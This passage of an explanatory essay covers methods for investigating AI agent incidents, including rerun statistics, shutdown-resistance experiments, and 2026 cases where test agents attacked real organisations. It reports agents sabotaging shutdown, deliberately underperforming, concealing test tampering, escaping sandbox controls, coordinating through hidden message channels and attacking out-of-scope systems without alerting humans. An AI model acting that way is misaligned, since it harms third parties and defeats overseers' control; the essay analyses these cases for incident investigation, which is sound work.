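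The way people ask also affects the answer. Tom's Hardware reports that Replit's agent made its admissions "when pushed", and by then Lemkin was understandably angry. A question that assumes guilt invites a confession, especially from a model that tends to agree with its user. Lemkin also asked the agent to rate the severity of its actions out of 100, and it gave him a number, though it is unclear what, if anything, the number measured.

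Even the agent's admission that it had broken explicit instructions doesn't prove that it had those instructions in its input when it made the deletion. Lemkin had worked with the agent for more than 100 hours, and a harness may shorten a conversation of that length. The code freeze could have dropped out of the agent's input before the deletion and returned when he complained about it. It is also unclear which rule he had stressed most. SaaStr's account connects his eleven warnings in capital letters with the code freeze, but The Register quotes him on the warnings directly after describing a database of fictional people that the agent had created.

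The case for a flawed configuration doesn't depend on the agent's confession. SaaStr reports that development and live use shared a database, so the agent could reach customer data while testing code. Separate databases would have protected the live data whatever the agent's reasons. The freeze was only an instruction that the software didn't enforce. Replit responded by separating the databases, improving rollback, giving the agent access to the documentation and developing a mode in which it could plan but not act.

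There is also evidence of misbehaviour from Lemkin, separate from the agent's own statements. On 20 July, after the deletion, he posted that there was no way to enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit, then reported that the agent had violated the freeze again seconds later. If the freeze was in its input on both occasions, the agent twice disregarded a plain instruction, and separating the databases wouldn't change that tendency. CPO Magazine reports that Masad had promised a postmortem to establish fully what had happened. The postmortem would need the agent's exact input before each violation to settle whether it disregarded the freeze.

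An explanation can still give investigators something to check. For instance, they can follow up the remark about empty queries by comparing the query results with what the database contained at the time. If the results were empty although the data was there, the agent may have acted on a false belief, as the invented agent did with customer 20881. Investigators should save the original conversation before asking any questions, because each question adds text that can influence later replies. They should then put neutral questions to several fresh copies of the conversation and see whether the answers agree, although consistent answers may only repeat the same plausible guess.

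If an angry manager asked the invented agent why it had ignored the ban on deleting customer 20881, the agent might well apologise for ignoring it, even though the trace shows that it had checked for open orders and received an empty list.

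## Rerunning the incident with one thing changed

The trace for customer 20881 points to a faulty order lookup, but it doesn't prove that the agent would have kept the account if the lookup had worked. To test that, the invented company can rerun the night in a safe copy of the original environment, with a working lookup and everything else unchanged. If the agent then stops deleting accounts with open orders, the faulty lookup was a cause.

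### What a rerun estimates

Because a model's output varies by chance, investigators need to estimate a probability:

P(harm | M, C, E)

This is the probability of harm given the model (M), the rest of the configuration (C), such as the prompt, settings and tools, and the environment (E), which here means the records and orders the agent encounters. To test one part of the configuration, investigators change that part alone, call the result C′, and estimate the difference:

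P(harm | M, C, E) − P(harm | M, C′, E)

If rerunning the incident with one part of the configuration changed gives a very different result, that part contributed to the harm. Replacing only the model shows whether another model would have done the same under the same configuration.

A single rerun is almost useless for identifying the cause. Suppose that, under that night's conditions, the agent deletes an account with an open order in 64% of runs. One rerun would end harmlessly 36% of the time, and two in a row would do so 13% of the time. A company that changed the prompt, reran the night once and saw no harm could easily believe it had found the cause.

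Investigators picked that night because something went wrong, so they can't use the incident itself as the baseline either. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the same problem in laboratory work. Researchers adjust a test setting until a model misbehaves, then remove one feature, such as a threat to replace the model, and see less misbehaviour. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because they stopped adjusting when the model happened to behave worse than usual. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. To allow for it, investigators should rerun the original conditions as often as the changed ones.

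The 32 deletions also count as one observation, because they all happened in one run. Each deletion stays in the agent's input, so an agent that has once treated an empty list as permission is likely to do so again. *Why did my model do that?*, an investigation of several models' questionable conduct, found a strong effect of this kind in DeepSeek R1. The model came across a note whose writer admitted to having made a test too easy, and was then asked whether it had seen anything suspicious. R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs when the writer was an earlier copy of itself, and in 7.4% when the writer was a human employee.

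### What to hold fixed

The investigators have to restore every layer of the configuration that was in force, including its faults. The 30-day setting must stay, even though it is wrong. Correcting it would take many accounts off the agent's list, which could reduce the harm for a reason unrelated to the lookup. They also need the customer and order data from a backup, and a clock set to the evening of the run.

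Leaving out irrelevant material changes the environment too. Järviniemi and colleagues varied how much unrelated content surrounded a task. With more of it, Anthropic's models misbehaved more, Meta's misbehaved less, and Google's hardly changed.

Investigators should leave only the randomness in the outputs uncontrolled. They should keep the temperature used in the incident but not fix the random seed, because they would learn no more from 100 identical runs than from one. It is also sensible to alternate between the conditions, in case the developer changes something on its servers partway through.

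Investigators may no longer have everything they need for a rerun. If the developer has retired the model, as xAI did with Grok 3, outsiders can't estimate the original probability. A rerun with the successor measures the successor's behaviour. If the successor also causes harm, the configuration is dangerous for more than one model. If it behaves well, the old model may have been at fault, but the configuration may also have needed a repair that the newer model makes less urgent. When a memory note or a search index is missing, investigators can try each plausible version. If the rate of harm stays about the same across versions, the missing piece doesn't matter much, but if the rate changes a lot, they can't settle the cause without the original.

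Where a rerun starts also affects the result. Starting from the input saved just before one deletion takes little compute, but that input already contains everything the agent had done until then. *Why did my model do that?* reports a test in which Kimi K2 Thinking could cheat at a guessing game by reading a file. The researchers restarted the model from different points in its earlier reasoning. With one saved run, it cheated often wherever they restarted it. With another, it rarely cheated once they kept the first 30 paragraphs. A rerun from late in the night can therefore show what the agent would do next, but investigators have to start earlier to find out what led to that behaviour.

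### Standing in for the tools

A rerun must not touch live systems, so the tools have to be simulated. The simplest method is to replay recorded results, so that a lookup for customer 20881 returns the empty list from the trace. But if the agent does something it didn't do during the incident, such as checking a delivery address, there is no recorded result to replay, and investigators are often most interested in those runs.

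A working copy of the database and order system can answer any request, and the deletion tool can delete from the copy and report success as usual. But the copy has to fail the same way the originals did. Ezell and colleagues include incompatible or outdated software libraries among the tool faults that can contribute to incidents, and anyone building a copy is likely to install current versions. If the invented company did that, the copied order system might return the open orders correctly, and the investigators would not reproduce the harm.

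Where no copy is possible, a language model can simulate the tool by generating plausible results. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such simulations are much cheaper than hand-built environments, but less structured and possibly of lower quality. They are best used for tools that nobody suspects. For the order lookup, the investigators need the exact result the agent received.

### Four hundred reruns of the invented night

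The invented company's investigators run each of four conditions 100 times. Every run starts at the beginning of the job and ends when the agent either deletes an account with an open order or finishes the list without doing so.

| Condition | Runs that deleted an account with an open order | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As on the night: the lookup returns an empty list | 64 of 100 | 54–73% |
| Lookup repaired | 3 of 100 | 1–8% |
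| Lookup still empty, but the prompt tells the agent to treat an empty result as unknown and ask | 8 of 100 | 4–15% |
| Another model, otherwise as on the night | 61 of 100 | 51–70% |

The intervals allow for the luck of the draw. If investigators repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. These are Wilson intervals, which *Why did my model do that?* also uses. For an observed proportion p from n runs, with z = 1.96, the limits are:

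[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly when p is near zero. For 3 harmful runs in 100, it gives a range from −0.3% to 6.3%, which includes impossible negative rates.

When no run ends in harm, investigators can use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the true rate of harm. If the true rate is p, the chance of n harmless runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a limit of roughly 3/n. After 100 harmless runs, the true rate could be as high as 3%, and after 1,000 it could be as high as 0.3%. An agent that does a job thousands of times a day could cause harm daily at either rate.

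### What the four rates support

Repairing the lookup and rewording the prompt each remove most of the harm, and the differences are far too large to be due to chance. The two intervals overlap, so the data don't show which repair is better. Changing the model makes an observed difference of only 3 percentage points, with a margin of about 13 either way, so the other model could be somewhat safer or somewhat worse.

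The count of harmful runs also omits the drawbacks of each repair. An empty list is the correct answer for a customer with no open orders, and 380 of the night's deletions concerned such customers. An agent that treats every empty list as unknown would ask a person about all 380. Repairing the lookup avoids this, as long as the order system also reports a failed search differently from one that finds no orders.

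The three harmful runs with the lookup repaired are worth reading closely, because they may be real misbehaviour, or the harness may have dropped the ban when it condensed the conversation. At a rate of three in 100, a company that ran the job every night could expect about 11 harmful runs a year, or anywhere from 4 to 31 if the true rate lies within the interval. This is a further reason to build a compulsory check into the deletion tool.

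Two models may share a weakness because developers train them on similar material by similar methods, so the second model's 61% doesn't show that the agent met the competent-person standard. The 36 runs in which the original agent held back also don't prove that it should have held back on the night. For customer 20881, the case for the agent still rests on the empty list in the trace.

### When blame doesn't divide into shares

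Of 100 runs, 64 ended in harm. Repairing the lookup prevents harm in 61 runs, and rewording the prompt prevents it in 56. These add up to more than 64 because most of the harmful runs needed both an empty list and a prompt that didn't explain what to do about one, so either repair prevents the same deletions. The blame therefore can't be split by dividing each figure by their total of 117, which would assign 52% to the lookup and 48% to the prompt.

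Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. Interactions can also hide a cause. In another experiment from *Why did my model do that?*, Kimi K2.5 had to improve a funding email for a company in Myanmar, and found a document showing that the company's main client used its product to watch an ethnic minority. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. Changing the company's country to Sweden reduced this only to 59%, a difference that chance could explain. But after the researchers removed several other reasons for concern, the same change reduced warnings from 19% to 3%. An investigator who had tested the country only in the original scenario would have ruled it out as a cause.

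Factors that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. OpenAI tentatively explained GPT-4o's flattery this way. In that case, testing one change at a time would not have revealed the problem.

The obvious answer is to test combinations, but they multiply quickly. Twelve factors with two settings each have 4,096 combinations. Järviniemi and colleagues, who studied 12 factors, drew the settings at random for each run and collected 628,653 samples across 23 models and 11 environments. They then fitted this formula:

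P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁ − c₂ − … − c₁₂))

Here b sets the starting rate for a particular model and environment, and each c is the amount that one factor adds or subtracts. The result converts into odds, the ratio of harmful to harmless runs. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds to percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% matters far more than a rise from 50% to 54%. In the invented case, repairing the lookup divides the odds of harm by about 57, rewording the prompt divides them by about 20, and changing the model divides them by 1.1. The formula only adds the factors together, so to detect an interaction between the lookup and the prompt, investigators would have to add a term for the combination and run the condition with both repairs in place.

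### Palisade's shutdown experiments

The best-documented dispute about what a rerun proves concerns models that resist being switched off. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, a notice warned that the computer would shut down. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs.

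The prompt in those runs didn't mention shutdown. Palisade then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Critics objected that the instructions conflicted, because a model that allowed the shutdown couldn't finish the problems. Palisade responded with four clearer prompts. The mildest included an instruction to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", and the strongest also gave this instruction priority over all others. Resistance fell, but OpenAI's models still often resisted. With the mildest prompt, the programming model codex-mini resisted in 47% of runs.

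Palisade also used reruns to check the models' explanations of their own behaviour. When the shutdown instruction was in the user's message, models often said they were ignoring it because higher-level instructions from the developer took priority. If that were the real reason, moving the instruction to the system prompt should have reduced the sabotage, but the sabotage increased.

Two further changes tested whether the models were trying to preserve themselves. Asking them to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself", to be shut down reduced resistance in o3 but not in the others. Warning them that they would never run again increased resistance substantially in every model tested. Palisade cautioned that this warning was unrealistic and that the models had probably recognised it as fiction.

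### Google DeepMind's reply

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated a similar setting and argued instead that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. Palisade hadn't yet released its code, so they rebuilt the setting from published transcripts. They checked that the models behaved consistently with those transcripts and that Palisade's prompts produced strong resistance in the copy.

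As before, the model learned that its next request for a problem would trigger the shutdown. DeepMind's team counted it as compliant only if it made that request immediately. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable. For example, DeepMind's team would count a model as non-compliant if it saved its answers before complying, even though it would pass Palisade's test.

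With no instruction about shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. When warned in advance that it must comply, it did so in 84%. In the remaining 16%, its reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. The team then wrote a prompt that put shutdown above all other instructions. Compliance rose to 100% and stayed there when the prompt added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. The same prompts produced full compliance in o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs each, which suggests the team hadn't merely tuned its wording to one model. By the rule of three, the true rate of non-compliance could still be as high as 0.3% for Gemini and 0.6% for the other two models.

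The successful prompt changed two things. Besides setting the priority, it told the model to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes made no request, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. So we can't tell from the 100% result how much of the improvement came from the clearer priority. In the team's cleaner control experiment, the shutdown notice came after the model had submitted its answers, so the shutdown no longer conflicted with the task. All three models complied every time, though a strong drive to survive should have made them resist there too.

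Palisade's warning increased resistance and DeepMind's had no effect, possibly because such a threat matters only when the model is unsure which instruction takes priority. A commenter on Palisade's post got results consistent with this after rewriting the task as a set of scoring rules that gave the model points for shutting down. Resistance fell to 0 or 1 in 100 runs, and stayed at 0 to 2 after the commenter added a line like Palisade's warning. However, the commenter had refined the wording on two of the models included in these results.

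### Later tests

Palisade later published a larger study of 13 models, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes in detail. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task still left the rate at 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

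Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* quotes Palisade's conclusion that clearer wording "often does not eliminate" resistance, and its argument that models in real use will often face conflicting instructions. That argument is sound, because operators can't foresee every conflict. Thorstad is more sceptical because the study used one task, nothing in it could cause serious harm, and most of the trouble came from one model. He also cites DeepMind's finding that better instructions eliminated the problem, but DeepMind didn't test Grok 4.

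A small independent replication supports both sides' measurements. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a one-week project that ran o4-mini 100 times in Palisade's environment. With Palisade's prompt, the model resisted shutdown in about 15% of runs, with an interval of 8 to 22%, compared with the 23.4% Palisade had reported. With prompts modelled on DeepMind's, it never resisted. The project replaced the system prompt, the user's message and the wording of the questions together, so it confirms that the combined change prevents resistance but doesn't show which part was necessary.

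### What remains disputed

Nobody in this dispute has good evidence that the models have a strong survival drive. Palisade had listed self-preservation as one of several hypotheses, and reported that the models' explanations usually referred to their task. DeepMind's team doesn't rule out a mild preference for survival, but considers the setting too sensitive to wording to measure one.

A commenter on DeepMind's post argued that a model resisting shutdown for the sake of a task is exactly what researchers have long feared. The commenter reasoned that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a capable system will tend to resist shutdown whatever its goal is. On this view, a prompt that stops the resistance shows only that the model currently gives more weight to explicit instructions, and nobody can write a prompt against every harmful shortcut. One of DeepMind's researchers replied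 that the results can be explained by the model following the instruction it took to be most important. The researcher said that a general tendency to self-preservation might also exist, but that these experiments were no evidence for it.

An incident investigator can leave that argument open. Codex-mini was told to allow the shutdown even if its task was unfinished, and no reasonable reading of that instruction supports sabotage, so it misbehaved in 47% of runs, whatever the cause. The runs in which the prompt didn't mention shutdown are more debatable, because the model had been told only to solve the problems. Even so, a competent person would normally report the conflict before disabling a computer's controls. A better prompt would reduce the sabotage in both cases, which makes it a good repair but doesn't prove that the original prompt was at fault.

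AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of work by Järviniemi and colleagues, draws the inference more cautiously. If a clarifying instruction stops the conduct, ambiguity is one reasonable explanation. If the conduct becomes more common when the model's goals conflict with people's, a deeper misalignment becomes more likely. The study found both patterns across its 11 environments. Factors that changed a model's incentives, such as a conflict of goals, accounted for about half of the explained variation, and factors such as extra instructions or the date accounted for the rest. AISI acknowledges that a different choice of factors might have produced a different split. Whether the misconduct would achieve anything made little difference, which is some evidence against models calculating the consequences.

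Other experiments have explored the question in new settings but have not settled it. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Palisade observed some resistance in a robot whose instructions allowed it to shut down. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research on models that acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing patterns in human writing or might be generally averse to harming other agents. An experiment that changed only what was about to be switched off could help distinguish these explanations.

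### How a changed factor can mislead

Even a carefully chosen change may not alter what the investigators meant to alter. *Why did my model do that?* describes a maths test in which models read a file warning that if they scored above 50%, the developers would make them unlearn their abilities instead of deploying them. DeepSeek R1 deliberately underperformed in 60.5% of runs. The researchers suspected that it had misread the file as a request to do badly, so they added a sentence saying that they wanted an accurate picture of its best work. R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs, because it often acknowledged the sentence and then found reasons to disregard it. Two more thorough clarifications together reduced the rate to 4.2%. Investigators who had stopped after the single sentence might have concluded that R1 understood the task and was protecting itself.

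The same clarifications reduced o3's rate from 31.6% to zero. That result is harder to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give outsiders o3's full reasoning, so they can't check whether the clarifications changed its understanding as intended.

A change can also introduce a new influence on the model. In the guessing game, the researchers replaced the description of a serious assessment with that of a casual game, and cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the reasoning showed that the casual version had encouraged the model to look for a hidden trick, which probably increased cheating and offset part of the drop. The serious framing may therefore have raised cheating by more than the figures suggest.

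*Model Incrimination*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, turns these lessons into a procedure in which investigators read the chain of thought to generate hypotheses, then test them by changing the environment. Since nobody has an independent record of why a model acted, the paper relies on agreement among separate experiments. It also reports a failed attempt to show that Kimi K2 Thinking didn't believe it was defying its user when it took shortcuts. Other possible explanations limited the researchers' confidence.

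Investigators should also record the changes that made no difference. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which trains models to explain their own behaviour, uses a report format that would suit an incident inquiry. The report begins with the behaviour and its measured baseline rate. It then lists each supported cause with the change that demonstrated it and the resulting shift in the rate, and each refuted hypothesis with the changes that had no effect. In the invented case, the report would list the model as a refuted cause, with its 61 runs as evidence, so a later team would know not to spend weeks replacing it.

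### When the model suspects a test

A model may behave differently in a rerun if it recognises that it is being tested. In DeepMind's setting, speculation about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge appeared in 33% of Gemini's non-compliant runs. When the prompt had warned Gemini about shutdown, there were fewer non-compliant runs, but 89% of them included this speculation. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore have been an attempt to solve a puzzle. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that conflicting directives and unintended hints can produce interesting behaviour that is only an artefact of the test setting.

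Suspecting a test can also make a model behave better. Palisade's post cites an Anthropic report in which models showed more self-preservation when their reasoning indicated they believed the situation was real. Rerunning an incident in an obviously artificial copy could therefore underestimate the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues could check for mentions of testing only in models whose reasoning was consistently available. Among these, the Claude 4.5 models mentioned testing most often, and the researchers warn that this complicates those models' results.

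Suspecting a test doesn't always change how a model behaves. With the funding email, Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically whether or not it mentioned that it might be in a test. *Why did my model do that?* suggests that noticing an artificial setting matters less when the model hasn't worked out what the researchers are measuring. The researchers still excluded the runs in which the model mentioned a test.

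Unlike these laboratories, the invented company can use the actual prompt, customer records and tool results from the night of the incident. It should keep the original server and folder names, since a database called "incident-copy" would reveal to the agent that it is being tested. The investigators can search the agent's reasoning for mentions of a test and compare the deletion rates in runs with and without them. If the agent deletes accounts less often when it mentions a test, the baseline of 64% is probably too low.

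## Test agents that entered real companies' systems in 2026

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real system as part of a test. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and AISI each disclosed that agents had attacked real organisations, or tried to, during cybersecurity tests. The test's set-up and the agent's conduct were both possible causes. To weigh them, investigators need to know what instructions the agent had, what its environment allowed, what signs it had that its target was real, and what it did next.

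Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises. Testers hide a piece of text, the flag, on another machine, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. Since attacking is the task, an attack alone isn't evidence of misbehaviour. An attack is misbehaviour if the target was outside the exercise and the agent knew this, or a competent person in its position would have known.

### An open connection at Irregular

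On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The incidents involved six test runs, four of them against the same organisation. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Irregular, which builds cybersecurity evaluations and helps run them, had supplied the test environments.

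Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. But the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about the connection at the time. The models still had their safety training, but to measure what they could do, Anthropic had left out the software that normally monitors Claude and blocks misuse.

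The configuration therefore had two faults. The actual environment differed from the one the prompt described, which is a deployment fault, and the prompt didn't specify which systems were in scope, which is a specification fault. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. A rerun with that statement added could test this, but Anthropic doesn't report one.

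The prompt's false claim that there was no internet also affects how to judge Claude's conduct. If the claim were true, every machine the agent could reach would belong to the exercise, and realistic details would not rule this out because test environments often include them. A competent human tester would also have believed this at first, much as the invented agent believed the empty list it received for customer 20881. The belief became harder to defend as evidence against it accumulated, and the three models responded to that evidence differently.

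| Model | What it did | What it concluded about its target | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Broke into a company whose web domain shared the fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised in all four runs that the company was real | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5, one run | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials it obtained from a security company | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated | Continued |
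| Internal research model, one run | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Recognised late in the run that the company was real | Stopped |

Opus 4.7 is the clearest case of misbehaviour. A competent tester who realised that the target was an outside company would have stopped and asked, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular could authorise an attack on a company that hadn't agreed to one. The open connection explains how Opus reached the company but not why it continued. According to Anthropic's analysis, models that recognised a real system and kept going assumed it was part of the challenge. But its description of the four Opus runs mentions that assumption for only two, so the other two remain unexplained.

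Mythos 5 is harder to judge. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. It didn't recognise the certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, and it took the 2026 date on the systems as proof that the environment was staged. The authorities and the date were genuine, and a model trained on older material should expect unfamiliar names and a later date on the real internet too, so neither was good evidence of a simulation. Mythos never reconsidered, even when automated scanners began installing its package.

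Mythos had also gone to great lengths to publish the package, including several failed attempts to get money for a phone number it wanted for registering an account. Anthropic says a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an evaluation. It also says the conduct fell short of ideal whatever Mythos believed, and that it will train its models further in this area. By the competent-person standard, that is a finding of misbehaviour, because someone who isn't sure whether the victims of an attack are real has a good reason not to launch it.

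It is less certain that Mythos believed it was in a simulation, because a chain of thought can contain a justification for something the model would have done anyway. Investigators could rerun the scenario with certificate authorities that Mythos recognises and a date it expects. If it published the package just as often, the reasons it gave did not lead it to continue.

The research model also broke into a company, and Anthropic concedes that it went further than it should have before stopping. But its decision to stop shows that the faulty set-up didn't compel a model to carry on. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison, since each model had a different scenario and came across different clues. That caveat matters more for Mythos, which may have had weaker evidence that its target was real, than for Opus, which concluded that its target was real, as the research model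 had, and carried on anyway.

Anthropic concluded that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". This fits the start of all six runs, and it fits the whole of the research model's run fairly well. It doesn't fit the later part of the four Opus runs, in which the model knew what the prompt had got wrong. The 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed don't add much support, because Anthropic doesn't say in how many of them a model both had a live connection and came across a real company. Without that number, readers can't work out a rate of misbehaviour from the six runs.

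### Meta and Google

Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta attributes the incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular that accidentally gave one of Meta's models internet access. The model then exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites a person who said it also changed the company's internal systems. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) notes reports that the test was a capture-the-flag exercise and questions how Meta authorises reduced safeguards during evaluations.

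A Meta spokesperson said that the misconfiguration "inadvertently allowed" the model to reach the internet (quoted in Willison, 2026). This statement covers only one of the four facts investigators need, namely what the environment allowed. It leaves out the model's instructions, the signs the model had that its target was real, and how it responded to those signs. The misconfiguration, like the role that Amazon blamed for the Kiro outage, explains why the act was possible but not why the agent chose it.

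Meta also said that its model had acted "in a manner similar to" earlier cases at other companies, but those cases differ from one another in important ways. The research model stopped when it recognised a real target and Opus 4.7 didn't, while OpenAI's agents had to break out of their environment before they could reach a real target. Without the transcript, outsiders can't tell which case Muse Spark resembled.

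Anthropic and Meta also describe Irregular's part differently. Anthropic describes a misunderstanding with Irregular and says it is approaching the repairs as if the responsibility were its own. Meta names only Irregular in its statement. Both accounts may be accurate, since their arrangements with Irregular may have differed. Even so, an operator that relies on a supplier's environment can check for an open connection before starting a test, and Anthropic lists this check among the measures that it and Irregular could have taken.

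In September, Google confirmed a case that also involved Irregular. When several developers' models get out of one supplier's environments, investigators should look for a common fault in how the supplier and its clients set up their tests. Finding one would protect the next test, but it wouldn't show whether any of the models needed retraining.

### The UK tests with internet access on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled, so an accidental connection cannot explain its case. In late July, agents working on a cyber challenge took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, nobody came to harm, according to its technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026).

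AISI ran the challenge 122 times across several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, according to figures quoted by Cyber Daily. AISI's announcement refers to a single challenge, but the technical report mentions two. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, 17 of the actions came from Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol.

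The configuration still had a gap. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that AISI identified five possible contributing factors. For example, AISI had disabled some safeguards, and nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. That omission excuses much of the agents' behaviour under a standard of literal conformity, but less under the competent-person standard. As in the gym booking case, this is because a competent person, here a professional security tester, would know to leave strangers' systems alone without written instructions.

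The agents took no unsanctioned action in the other 112 runs, about 92% of the total. If the connection was on throughout, it was therefore necessary for the harm but not sufficient. Something else made the difference, such as the model, chance, or where the agent got stuck. An investigator would compare the ten runs with the others to find where they diverged.

Mythos 5 took 17 actions and Sol took two, but the difference may not be due to the model. Actions within a run aren't independent. If each run used one model, Sol's two actions came from one or two of the ten runs, and Mythos accounted for the other eight or nine. A fair comparison also needs the total number of runs each model had. If Mythos had most of the 122, it may have been no worse than Sol.

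Anthropic and AISI each disclosed a test in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action. In Anthropic's test, the model was wrongly told it had no internet access, while AISI deliberately gave it access. This suggests that the accidental connection and the misunderstanding behind it don't fully explain the model's conduct in Anthropic's test. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a rerun would be.

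It is unclear how well the agents in AISI's tests understood whom they were targeting. The technical report refers to "what were, in practice, real people and organisations", which leaves open the possibility that the agents thought these targets were part of the exercise. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes the institute's finding of "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours". Deception could indicate that an agent knew it was doing something it shouldn't, but deceiving a fictional employee is normal in a hacking exercise. An attempt to deceive the testers would be much stronger evidence of misbehaviour.

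### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents had clearer instructions than Claude did and faced a stronger barrier. In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that test whether an agent can exploit a specified vulnerability in a program. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' conduct. Two of the three work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August 2026) reports that the instructions clearly limited each agent to the specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail.

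OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. The agents could install software from a shared internal store, and some discovered that they could also use it to leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. According to OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, agents exploited a previously unknown vulnerability in the store to reach the internet. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

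About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic emphasises that Claude used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's models defeated a control. The distinction matters for the diagnosis as well as for Anthropic's reputation, because an agent can misunderstand why a connection is open, but it is harder to defeat a control without realising that somebody wanted it there.

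### What the agents knew

The reasoning in the agents' transcripts contradicts early accounts, which were more charitable to the agents. Those accounts were a reasonable reading of the agents' actions. In late July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the agents might not have considered their work cheating. It quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and seemed to be exploring what it could do.

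Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' full chains of thought. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of its task, but they based this finding on only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it can't establish what all 700 agents believed.

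Agents in the same set-up behaved differently. One read about the attack, called it malicious and stayed out. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers because of the ethical risk. A third asked the message board for consent to email a researcher and request access to a dataset. A fellow agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the email was never sent. The agents could evidently recognise limits and sometimes keep to them. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, and no agent tried to alert a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six that had considered it.

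The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the transcripts, which weakens their analysis. They found that Sol made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. This bias would tend to make the agents look better, so it gives little reason to doubt the finding that they knew they were out of bounds. But the investigators couldn't rule out that Sol had misled them in other ways.

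### What the agents wanted

The agents attacked Hugging Face to pass their test, and nobody who examined the records found that they had set out to harm the company. The two reports differ on how the attack was supposed to help. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to steal. According to Wijk and colleagues, they mainly wanted to find out how the scorer (the program that would mark their answers) worked.

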